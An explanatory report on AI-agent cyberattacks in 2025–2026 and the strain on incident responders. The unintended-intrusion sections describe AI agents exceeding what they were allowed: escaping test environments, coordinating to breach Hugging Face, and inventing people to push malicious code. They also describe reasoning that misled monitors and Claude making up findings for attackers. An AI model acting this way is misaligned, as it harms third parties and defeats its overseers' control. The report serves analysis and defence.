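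This qualifies as several agents coordinating, but it's hard to tell how much the agents helped one another. Anthropic writes that Claude divided up the work, but also that the surrounding software tracked progress, moved the attack from phase to phase and combined results. This was also hard to tell in Singer and colleagues' experiments, where ordinary programs did much of the work too. The group's agents kept their targets separate, so the group could probably have attacked 30 organisations at once without any coordination between those attacks.

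People chose the targets and approved each new stage: the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen login details to go further into a network, and the final selection of data to take and keep. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way into a network, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

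These times suggest that a few people could have supervised attacks on 30 organisations. An operator who spends ten minutes on review after each hour of the model's work could keep about seven intrusions going. With two minutes of review after every four hours, the operator could keep about 120 going.

Claude's errors made it harder to supervise. It often overstated what it had found and occasionally made up data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Checking slows attackers much as waiting for a manager slows defenders. It probably slows them less now, given GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the Zero Energy range.

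The figure of 80% to 90% is a rough estimate. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of the group's requests, but doesn't say what unit of work it counted. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude, so the human share leaves out any planning or checking that the operators did elsewhere. At its peak, the system carried out several operations a second, which is too fast for a person to have typed each instruction but doesn't show who made the important choices. The attack couldn't proceed without the operators' approval, even if giving it took only two minutes and was a tiny share of the work.

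Anthropic spent ten days establishing the extent of the campaign. It closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic was responding as the provider of the misused product, and it doesn't report when the victims noticed the intruders or how long they took to remove them. The case therefore provides little evidence about the victims' incident response. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, so closing the Claude accounts may not have ended the intrusions.

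The main criticism of Anthropic's account is that it gives outsiders little to check. Anthropic names no victims and lists no technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own logs. Investigators often withhold victims' names, but they can still publish traces. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice about later attacks, lists about 100 network addresses without naming any victims. Similar traces from 2025 might have let others confirm that the intrusions took place, but checking Anthropic's estimate of how people and AI divided the work would still require its private records of how the group used Claude.

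One company's descriptions of the same attack can point to different grades. In its August 2025 account of an extortion scheme it had identified that June, Anthropic wrote that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to steal and how to word the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. Later, when contrasting the scheme with the espionage campaign, Anthropic said people were still directing operations. The one-agent grade seems right for the extortion scheme, though the later description makes it sound closer to assistance.

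### Government agencies in Mexico and Taiwan

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a small group used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government agencies, according to the security company Gambit Security. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the group breached nine agencies. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* reports that it breached at least ten, including a financial institution, and stole about 195 million records.

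ThaiCERT reports that the attackers gave Claude more than 1,000 prompts. That is at least 13 a day over two and a half months, so people evidently directed the model regularly. Gambit found that Claude still did a large share of the hands-on work in the victims' systems, while an ordinary program sent stolen data to OpenAI's model for analysis (described in VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*). The attackers therefore used one closely supervised agent and a second model that analyzed the data a program sent it, rather than a team of agents.

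Gambit described the attack publicly on 24 February but held back its full report until 10 April to give victims more time to respond. Some may therefore still have been dealing with the intrusion nearly two months after the attackers stopped.

The July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government became public in August. Dream, an Israeli AI company, says agents mapped 21 government systems, got into 85 user accounts and copied 2,500 personnel records in four days. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that experts believed it was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* attributes a similar claim to Dream.

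Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described the attack more modestly, as a "hybrid approach" that combined AI agents with conventional operations. Dream's findings don't clearly contradict this, since the company said the agents automated and coordinated "much of" the intrusion, including reconnaissance and deciding where to attack next. The case therefore qualifies as coordination among several agents, but not as an attack without human involvement. Whether it was the first of its kind also depends partly on the definition, because the 2025 espionage campaign had already reached government agencies with people approving only the main steps.

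Little is public about the response. The ministry confirmed the attack after the Financial Times reported it, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that Taiwan detected the attacks and that the affected bodies successfully "handled" them, but other coverage credits Dream with the discovery. It isn't clear who noticed first, or whether anyone contained the attack during those four days or only afterwards. Four days would have given a human team ample time to act.

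### The theft of Ukrainian records

In October 2026, the security company SOCRadar reported that a Russian-speaking criminal had stolen more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes the attacker as an initial access broker, someone who breaks into networks and sells the access to other criminals. The attacks had been under way since at least July and had not stopped when SOCRadar published its findings.

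The attacker ran a largely automated campaign against websites and online shops worldwide and, at the same time, a manual campaign against Ukrainian energy companies and other infrastructure, including a heating provider in Kharkiv. The automated campaign used 51 specialised agents built on Claude. A separate AI system also took part in the attacks.

In a single automated run, the attacker scanned 4,708 targets and gained administrative access to 429 websites, or about 9%. The attacker then installed backdoors 32 times in 61 seconds, too fast for any analyst to intervene between the first installation and the last. But conventional programs can also repeat a prepared action that quickly, so the speed alone doesn't show that the agents were coordinating or even making decisions.

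The number of agents is also weak evidence. The 51 agents might run at the same time and share what they find, or they might be 51 sets of instructions for one model, only a few of which run at any time. But SOCRadar describes a division of labour between scanning, breaking in and the work that follows, which supports grading the automated campaign as the work of several agents. The theft of the 628,000 records can't be graded because the published description doesn't clearly attribute it to either operation.

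An attack this broad could burden many responders, however much the agents helped one another. If the 429 websites have different owners, each owner has to find out what happened and remove the attacker. Large companies may have a security team to do this, but small online shops probably don't, and some of their owners may never learn of the intrusion.

SOCRadar discovered the campaign because the attacker had left a server open to the internet. The server contained records of the AI sessions, the attacker's programs and data stolen from victims. These files are better evidence of how someone used AI than traces on a victim's network, which may look the same whether a person or an agent left them. The same campaign might have remained unknown if the attacker had been more careful.

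Other reports from the autumn describe attacks that used multiple agents. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used a multi-agent system to steal thousands of login details. In October, The Hacker News reported on three campaigns analysed by the security company TrendAI, including one that used 44 agents against targets in Japan. The number of agents or stolen login details doesn't show whether a single agent with the same computing budget would have achieved less.

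### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, detected an attack on its systems on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later after an initial investigation, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). It told the public on 19 November, after Politico reported the attack. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) notes that the EU had never before reported an attack that used an AI tool.

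The attack on the European Commission reportedly disrupted systems for payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) adds that email reportedly kept working and the Commission's highest internal crisis board met urgently in early November.

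The Commission's own precautions, rather than the attackers, may have caused most of this disruption. According to *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the institution "temporarily took down several applications" as a protective measure. The Commission faced a larger version of the payroll decision described earlier and chose certain disruption over the risk of something worse. It hasn't said how much of the downtime its precautions caused.

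By 19 November, four weeks after detection, most applications were working again and the Commission had contained many parts of the campaign. But Regnier declined to say whether the attack had ended or how large it was. Investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff as a whole, and he knew of no ransom demand.

The response is still open after four weeks and has clearly taken a good deal of work, but its length doesn't show that the responders were overwhelmed, since recoveries of weeks or months are now common. Outsiders can't judge the strain on the Commission's team without knowing how many people worked on the case and what other work they put aside. The Commission had disclosed two other incidents earlier in the year, which officials haven't linked to this one.

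Regnier's description of the attack as an "AI-generated cyber campaign" isn't enough to grade it. The EU institutions' security service reportedly identified the attackers' tool, which automates finding and exploiting weaknesses. Knowing the tool doesn't reveal whether one agent or several took part, whether they exchanged findings, or how often people stepped in.

Martin reports an FBI warning that some intrusions using this tool went from initial targeting to privileged access "in under three hours". The Commission took four days to confirm its attack. The two times are not directly comparable, because the FBI was describing the fastest cases, which may not include this one, and a team can isolate systems before it has confirmed an attack. Still, the difference shows why organisations may have to act on incomplete evidence.

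### The NCSC's account of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its account, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, describes incidents in several sectors in which attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out parts of an intrusion. Developers built this software for authorised security testing, but attackers can now combine it with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

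The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The conventional programs the agents ran also gave attackers no ability they would typically have lacked. According to the NCSC, the agents had the advantages of working faster than people, searching more thoroughly, learning from failures immediately and costing little to run on a large scale.

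The NCSC says that established security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen, so organisations don't need to wait for a new kind of defence. But many leave known weaknesses in place for years, and they may have escaped attack only because nobody had looked for them. If agents now find those weaknesses within minutes, responders can receive many more cases even though no single attack is more sophisticated than before.

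Agents' activity is "noisy", which makes it easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that this may change. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attacker a foothold for further activity by agents or people.

One grade can't cover all these incidents because people and agents may have divided the work differently. In some, an agent may have broken in and a person then taken over, while in others agents may have done nearly everything. The NCSC hasn't published a count of the incidents or a breakdown of what people did in them.

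The US cyber agency CISA reached much the same conclusion a week later in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. CISA found that attackers are using the same methods against the same weaknesses, but against more organisations and by more routes. It cites the NCSC's account, so the two aren't fully independent, but it describes US incidents that it responded to itself. Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

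CISA wouldn't say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the FBI's notice of 5 December describes "largely automated" attacks since at least October but doesn't identify the agencies attacked or those responsible. The notice uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for AI. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup (2026) in *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments*.

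Descriptions such as "numerous" and "a marked rise" are too vague to give the arrival rate that a queueing model needs. They are consistent with the surge in demand for incident responders in 2026, but they don't show how much of that surge came from AI agents.

ThreatRoundup reports one count, of control panels for a widely used AI attack tool that were visible on the internet. Data collected between June and November showed 8,427 panels. About 90% of them first appeared after the site hosting the tool's code had removed it, so the removal evidently didn't stop the tool from spreading. But the count is a poor measure of how many attacks took place, because some of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers, and a single panel could be used in no intrusions or in hundreds.

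### Which attacks become public

Published cases are not a representative sample of attacks with AI agents, because someone has to detect an attack and recognise that AI played a part before it can be reported as one. Noisy attacks are easier to detect, so the NCSC's finding that agents are noisy may partly reflect which attacks people noticed. The same applies to its finding about old weaknesses, because an attacker who used an unknown flaw would be less likely to set off an alarm.

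The way investigators recognise AI can also distort the trend. Once agencies publish the traces of a particular tool, security teams look for them and may attribute to AI some attacks they would previously have attributed to people. Better recognition could explain part of the autumn's rise, although agencies in several countries have reported similar attacks and are unlikely all to be wrong that they are increasing. Investigators may also make the opposite error and mistake an agent that leaves no distinctive traces for a skilled person.

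AI developers can see only the attacks that use their own services. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign because the group used Claude, and it acknowledges that it can't see how people use other companies' models. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer could have noticed. Well-known commercial models are therefore probably overrepresented in the public cases.

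Many of those reporting the intrusions also have a commercial interest in their findings. SOCRadar, Gambit Security and TrendAI sell security products or services, and alarming discoveries attract customers. Dream gains similar attention when others call its discovery a world first. Anthropic sells Claude, the model that the spies misused, and its report recommends that security teams try AI for defence. It therefore had a reason to stress how capable Claude was, but also a reason to keep quiet about the misuse and play down Claude's part. Its admission that Claude invented results is more credible because it makes the product look worse.

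Victims have different reasons to be selective about what they disclose. A government that has lost records would like to say that it handled the incident. Regnier defended the Commission's four weeks of silence by arguing that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. The argument is reasonable during an investigation, but it also means that the people who know most about response times are often the least willing to publish them.

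The largest gap in the evidence is data on failed attacks. Anthropic was unusual in reporting both the approximate number of targets and the number of confirmed successes. Most accounts start with a successful intrusion and omit how many others the same attackers attempted. Without data on failures, nobody can estimate how often AI agents get through real defences, or whether teams of agents do so more often than agents working alone.

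## Unintended intrusions by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Most were being tested on their hacking ability, though one was researching medical spending. Developers and testers keep detailed records of what their agents do, so they can often establish when an intrusion began and how long it went unnoticed. Victims of criminal attacks have to work this out from traces in their own systems.

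### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, agents entered its production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an "autonomous AI agent system" but didn't know whose it was.

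Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and it discovered the intrusion by connecting several of those alerts. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the log contained real attack data. They switched to AI agents using an open-weight model on the company's own computers and completed the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

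In under 13 hours over the weekend, the agents went from running commands on one part of a server to having administrative access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend timing had slowed its response.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. The agents had escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in shared software.

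OpenAI's technical report describes two alerts before the intrusion. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed an internal service, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

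OpenAI had therefore noticed its agents misbehaving two weeks before they entered Hugging Face. It admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. IANS Research is more direct in the title of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data. Two days later, OpenAI received another alert, this time about agents attacking its own systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after that alert, and before then the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and told the company. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face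 did.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed the activity only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. The timeline is compatible with both accounts. OpenAI's own monitoring produced the alert of 19 July, but that alert concerned something else and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

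Removing the agents completely was also difficult. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material earlier agents had left behind. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but it then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

### How the agents worked together

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

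The agents divided the work among themselves. One posted working login details it had found, and another later shared a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to help. One coordinator gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tests to get information for the group, though at other times they stopped cooperating and came into conflict.

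This is the clearest public case of AI agents coordinating in a real intrusion. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long time to work. But nobody has tested this by giving a single agent the same total computing budget and target. Many of the 700 agents may also have added little, since OpenAI attributes the main sequence of steps into Hugging Face to one instance of the research model, although that instance could draw on what the others had shared.

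The attack was already weakening when Hugging Face ended it. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' test runs had finished, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The remaining agents still copied private source code on 13 July.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They didn't assess OpenAI's response, so the dates of its alerts and decisions come from OpenAI's own account.

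### AISI's test

AISI had a similar problem later in July. It carried out 122 test runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, with the developers' safeguards against misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

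In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused to approve it, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Deciding to stop was easier than in the earlier payroll example because stopping a test doesn't disrupt any customers. It took three days to notice the activity because AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran.

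One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and files it had left behind. The coordination was looser than at Hugging Face, since the agents passed on resources but apparently didn't divide up a plan.

### Anthropic's search through old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could initially reach had not noticed the intrusions.

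Irregular, the security company behind CyScenarioBench, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the machines connected. Claude got into the organisations' systems by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords.

In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The repository's automated security removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already downloaded and run it. In another incident, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. It may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the record of that run.

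In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff found it in August while collecting records for an outside review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Each of the four incidents involved a single instance of Claude that did not try to coordinate with other agents.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

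### The Australian Medicare portal

The Medicare breach went unreported for much longer than the one at Hugging Face. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government agency Services Australia runs a website with statistics about it. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into the site. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

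Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened it about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

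Of the 88 days between the breach and the confirmation, OpenAI took up to 54 to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell anyone at Services Australia. The agency took the other five, so a faster government response could have saved at most five days. In the meantime, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*), and the company apologized on 29 September (Xinhua, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*).

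A few days earlier, OpenAI had also disclosed that its models had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

### Detection, containment and notification

The table compares the incidents at OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic. Detection means the first time anyone noticed the actions against outsiders, so it leaves out OpenAI's earlier alerts about its own systems.

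| Incident | Who noticed first | Start to detection | Detection to containment | Start to notification by the tester or developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | About 2 days at most | Within the same 2 days | 9 days |
| AISI | The tester | 3 days | About 1 hour | 10 days at most |
| Anthropic, from April | The developer | About 3 months for the earliest | Agents had already stopped | About 3 months for the earliest |
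| Anthropic, January | The developer | 6 to 8 months | Agent had already stopped | About 8 months at most |
| Medicare portal | The developer | 54 days at most | Agent had already stopped | 83 days |

Security staff watching live systems noticed the agents within days, but the intrusions found in old records had gone unnoticed for weeks or months. Those longer delays arose because nobody had been looking at the records, and because OpenAI waited about a month after finding the Medicare breach before it sent a warning. A shortage of responders had little to do with them. At Hugging Face, the most damaging delay occurred because OpenAI judged that an alert wasn't serious enough to stop a test.

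Coordination evidently didn't help the agents stay hidden. Hugging Face noticed the attack by 700 agents, while single agents broke into other organisations undetected. A large group may be easier to spot because it does more, but Hugging Face may also have had better monitoring than the other victims.

The cases also suggest that many intrusions are missing from public reports. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic first contacted had not noticed theirs, and Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI. Four organisations are too few to estimate how often intrusions go unnoticed. But if criminals had carried out the three unnoticed intrusions, no developer would have gone through its records and told the victims.

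### Faulty tests or misaligned models

Some people blame the tests more than the models. McKerchar (2026), writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, says the Hugging Face breach is more about containment than about the attacker, and argues that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. Anthropic initially took a similar view of its own incidents, describing them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developers didn't intend).

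There is good evidence that the test design affected how the agents behaved. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that using the instructions and software from its public products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. At AISI, some instructions wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs with adequate instructions.

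By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that Claude had dismissed considerable evidence that its targets were real and had recklessly kept going. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a faulty test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

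OpenAI's experiment varied the set-up and Anthropic's varied the model, and both changes made a large difference. The best explanation is therefore that faulty tests gave the agents the opportunity to intrude and misaligned behaviour led them to take it. Proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents regardless of how the models behaved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately provided internet access, so the models' restraint mattered more in that case.

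Misaligned reasoning can also mislead the systems meant to detect it. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which check a model's written reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that can block actions during a run reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

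## The workload of incident responders in 2026

In October 2026, some incident response firms began turning victims away. These firms investigate intrusions for many clients, so they notice when attacks increase across the economy. Their accounts to journalists are fairly good evidence of how busy they were, but much weaker evidence of how far AI agents were responsible.

### Black October

On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued security updates at record rates since June, but that there was no sign yet of a comparable rise in attacks.

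October's first widely noticed incidents hit companies that provide platforms for building and running AI software. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine that disclosed incidents between 6 and 30 October. Read and McCarthy, who work for Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, added three more in early November. They attribute the series to AI agents.

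The month's best-known emergency began when OpenAI's technology helped to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that web servers use to assemble pages. About 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP, according to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026). The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade and could let an outsider take control of a server. OpenAI said that, as far as it knew, AI had found them before attackers did.

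Security updates came out on 21 October, and governments and companies briefly took dozens of websites offline to install them. CISA said that day that it had not seen anyone exploit the flaws. Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that on 26 October CISA listed them as exploited and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems. By 28 October, China-linked hackers had used the flaws against targets in four countries and taken over 24 firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into and out of a network. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that one of these intrusions reached a network linked to the US government.

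Twenty-four firewalls is a small number for a flaw in so much of the web. The rapid updates may have prevented far more intrusions, or the flaw may have been harder to exploit than people feared. The count was also early and would have missed attackers who got in undetected.

The rush on response firms began too early for the PHP flaws to have caused it, although people use "Black October" for both the flaws and the month's attacks. Six of the nine platforms had disclosed their incidents before the PHP updates came out, and the security company Palo Alto Networks dates the rise in demand for its responders from about mid-September. Lake adds that some of the month's incidents resulted from human error.

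### Victims turned away

Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli response firm Sygnia, told Reuters that on 29 October the firm turned away a cryptocurrency company, several European companies and an American company facing a ransom demand. He said it rejected as many victims that day as it had from January to June (Reuters story carried in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). He did not give the number, and the comparison means less if Sygnia rejected only a handful of victims in those six months.

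EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) cites an NBC News report of 9 November in which executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll said that some organisations had been refused emergency help. Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes the same three businesses, as Google owns Mandiant. Hogg's *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (2026) reports that Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found that the response firms he called for help were at capacity.

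A victim's chance of getting help depends partly on its contracts. Many response firms sell retainers, in which a client pays in advance for a claim on the firm's time. The insurance broker Marsh warned on 12 November that retainer clients may get priority, while others may get help only if staff are free. Response firms on an insurer's approved list may not have kept time free for the insurer's customers. The shortage therefore probably hurts organisations that never planned for an emergency most. Marsh earns money by helping companies prepare for such risks, but its warning follows from how retainers work.

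A victim that one firm rejects may find another firm the same afternoon, or it may wait a week while the intruder moves through its network. No firm appears to have published how many rejected victims found help elsewhere, or how long they waited. The refusals are therefore evidence that particular firms were full, but they can't be used to estimate how much harm the shortage did.

### How much demand rose

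Reuters surveyed 16 response, technology and insurance firms in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan. Many estimated that breaches had increased by between 30% and 100%. The table gives the clearest figures for individual firms.

| Firm | What it counted | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Fivefold | Not stated |
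| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Threefold | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | +72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | About two-thirds more | October 2025 or a comparable period |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | +60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | +41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen | Incidents | +27% | October 2025 |
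| Sophos | Incidents | None | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Incidents | None | October 2025 |

Kobie (2026) opens *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* by saying that breaches have doubled since last year. A doubling is the top of the range Reuters gave, and two firms saw no increase.

The firms' figures differ partly because they counted different things. When response firms are full, a victim may call several of them, and each one records a request. If 100 victims each call three firms instead of one, the industry receives 300 requests instead of 100. This could have inflated the threefold rise in requests that *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports for Wiz's own response team. Counts of incidents that firms worked on avoid most of this double counting, but they can understate a rise in demand because full firms can't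 take on more cases.

The measured increase in workload also depends on the comparison period. Justin Timothy, a consultant at GuidePoint, said he was already swamped before Black October because ransomware gangs had returned from a summer lull. A comparison with the 2026 average, such as Cisco's, includes some of this seasonal rise, while a comparison with the previous October mostly removes it.

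The survey did not use a random sample, and most of the firms sell the help they describe as scarce. Reports of a shortage encourage companies to buy retainers and security software. But Sophos and Huntress had the same incentive and still reported no increase. The firms' reports may differ because they have different clients. A surge concentrated among cloud and software companies would affect some responders much more than others.

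### Cases that need more people

Responders' workload depends on how much work each case takes as well as the number of cases. In *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, Sabin (2026) interviewed Troy Bettencourt, who leads Palo Alto Networks' response practice. He said that investigations one consultant could once have handled now needed teams of 5 to 20 people. He also said that demand had risen by double digits in six weeks and that even the firm's subcontractors were at full capacity.

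A firm with 60 responders can work on 60 cases at once if each needs one responder, 12 if each needs five, and only 3 if each needs 20. As cases needed more responders, the firm would have to start turning victims away, even if no more victims called than before.

The effect would be large even if most cases stayed small. If nine cases in ten still need one person and the tenth needs 20, the average is 2.9 people per case, and the firm's 60 responders can cover about 20 cases at once instead of 60.

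However, larger teams may finish sooner. If five people complete in one week what took one person five weeks, the firm works on fewer cases at once but closes as many in a year. Its capacity over time depends on the total hours each case takes, which Bettencourt didn't give. The closest figure comes from Sophos, which had 23% more billable hours for the same number of incidents. At that rate, a fixed staff could handle about 19% fewer cases, a real loss but much smaller than the drop from 60 to 12. The extra hours may also include work that clients ordered because the news had worried them.

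Palo Alto Networks' figures are hard to reconcile. On 3 December, EconoTimes' *AI-Driven Incidents Add Pressure as Companies Prepare for Post-Quantum Security* (2026) reported that Unit 42, the company's threat-intelligence and response business, had seen a fourfold rise in case volume. If four times as many cases each took five times as many hours, the firm would need 20 times the staff. It has moved employees from other projects into incident response, but it can hardly have expanded that much. It probably uses the larger teams on only some cases, and the fourfold figure may cover a longer period than Bettencourt's six weeks.

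Researchers at Palo Alto Networks told Jones that security teams would have to make structural changes to handle the workload. That is plausible if the increase lasts, but the firm sells products to companies making such changes.

### Four kinds of work

Actual intrusions were only one of the things that kept security staff busy that autumn. They take the most work per case, and most of the firms in the Reuters survey were trying to count them.

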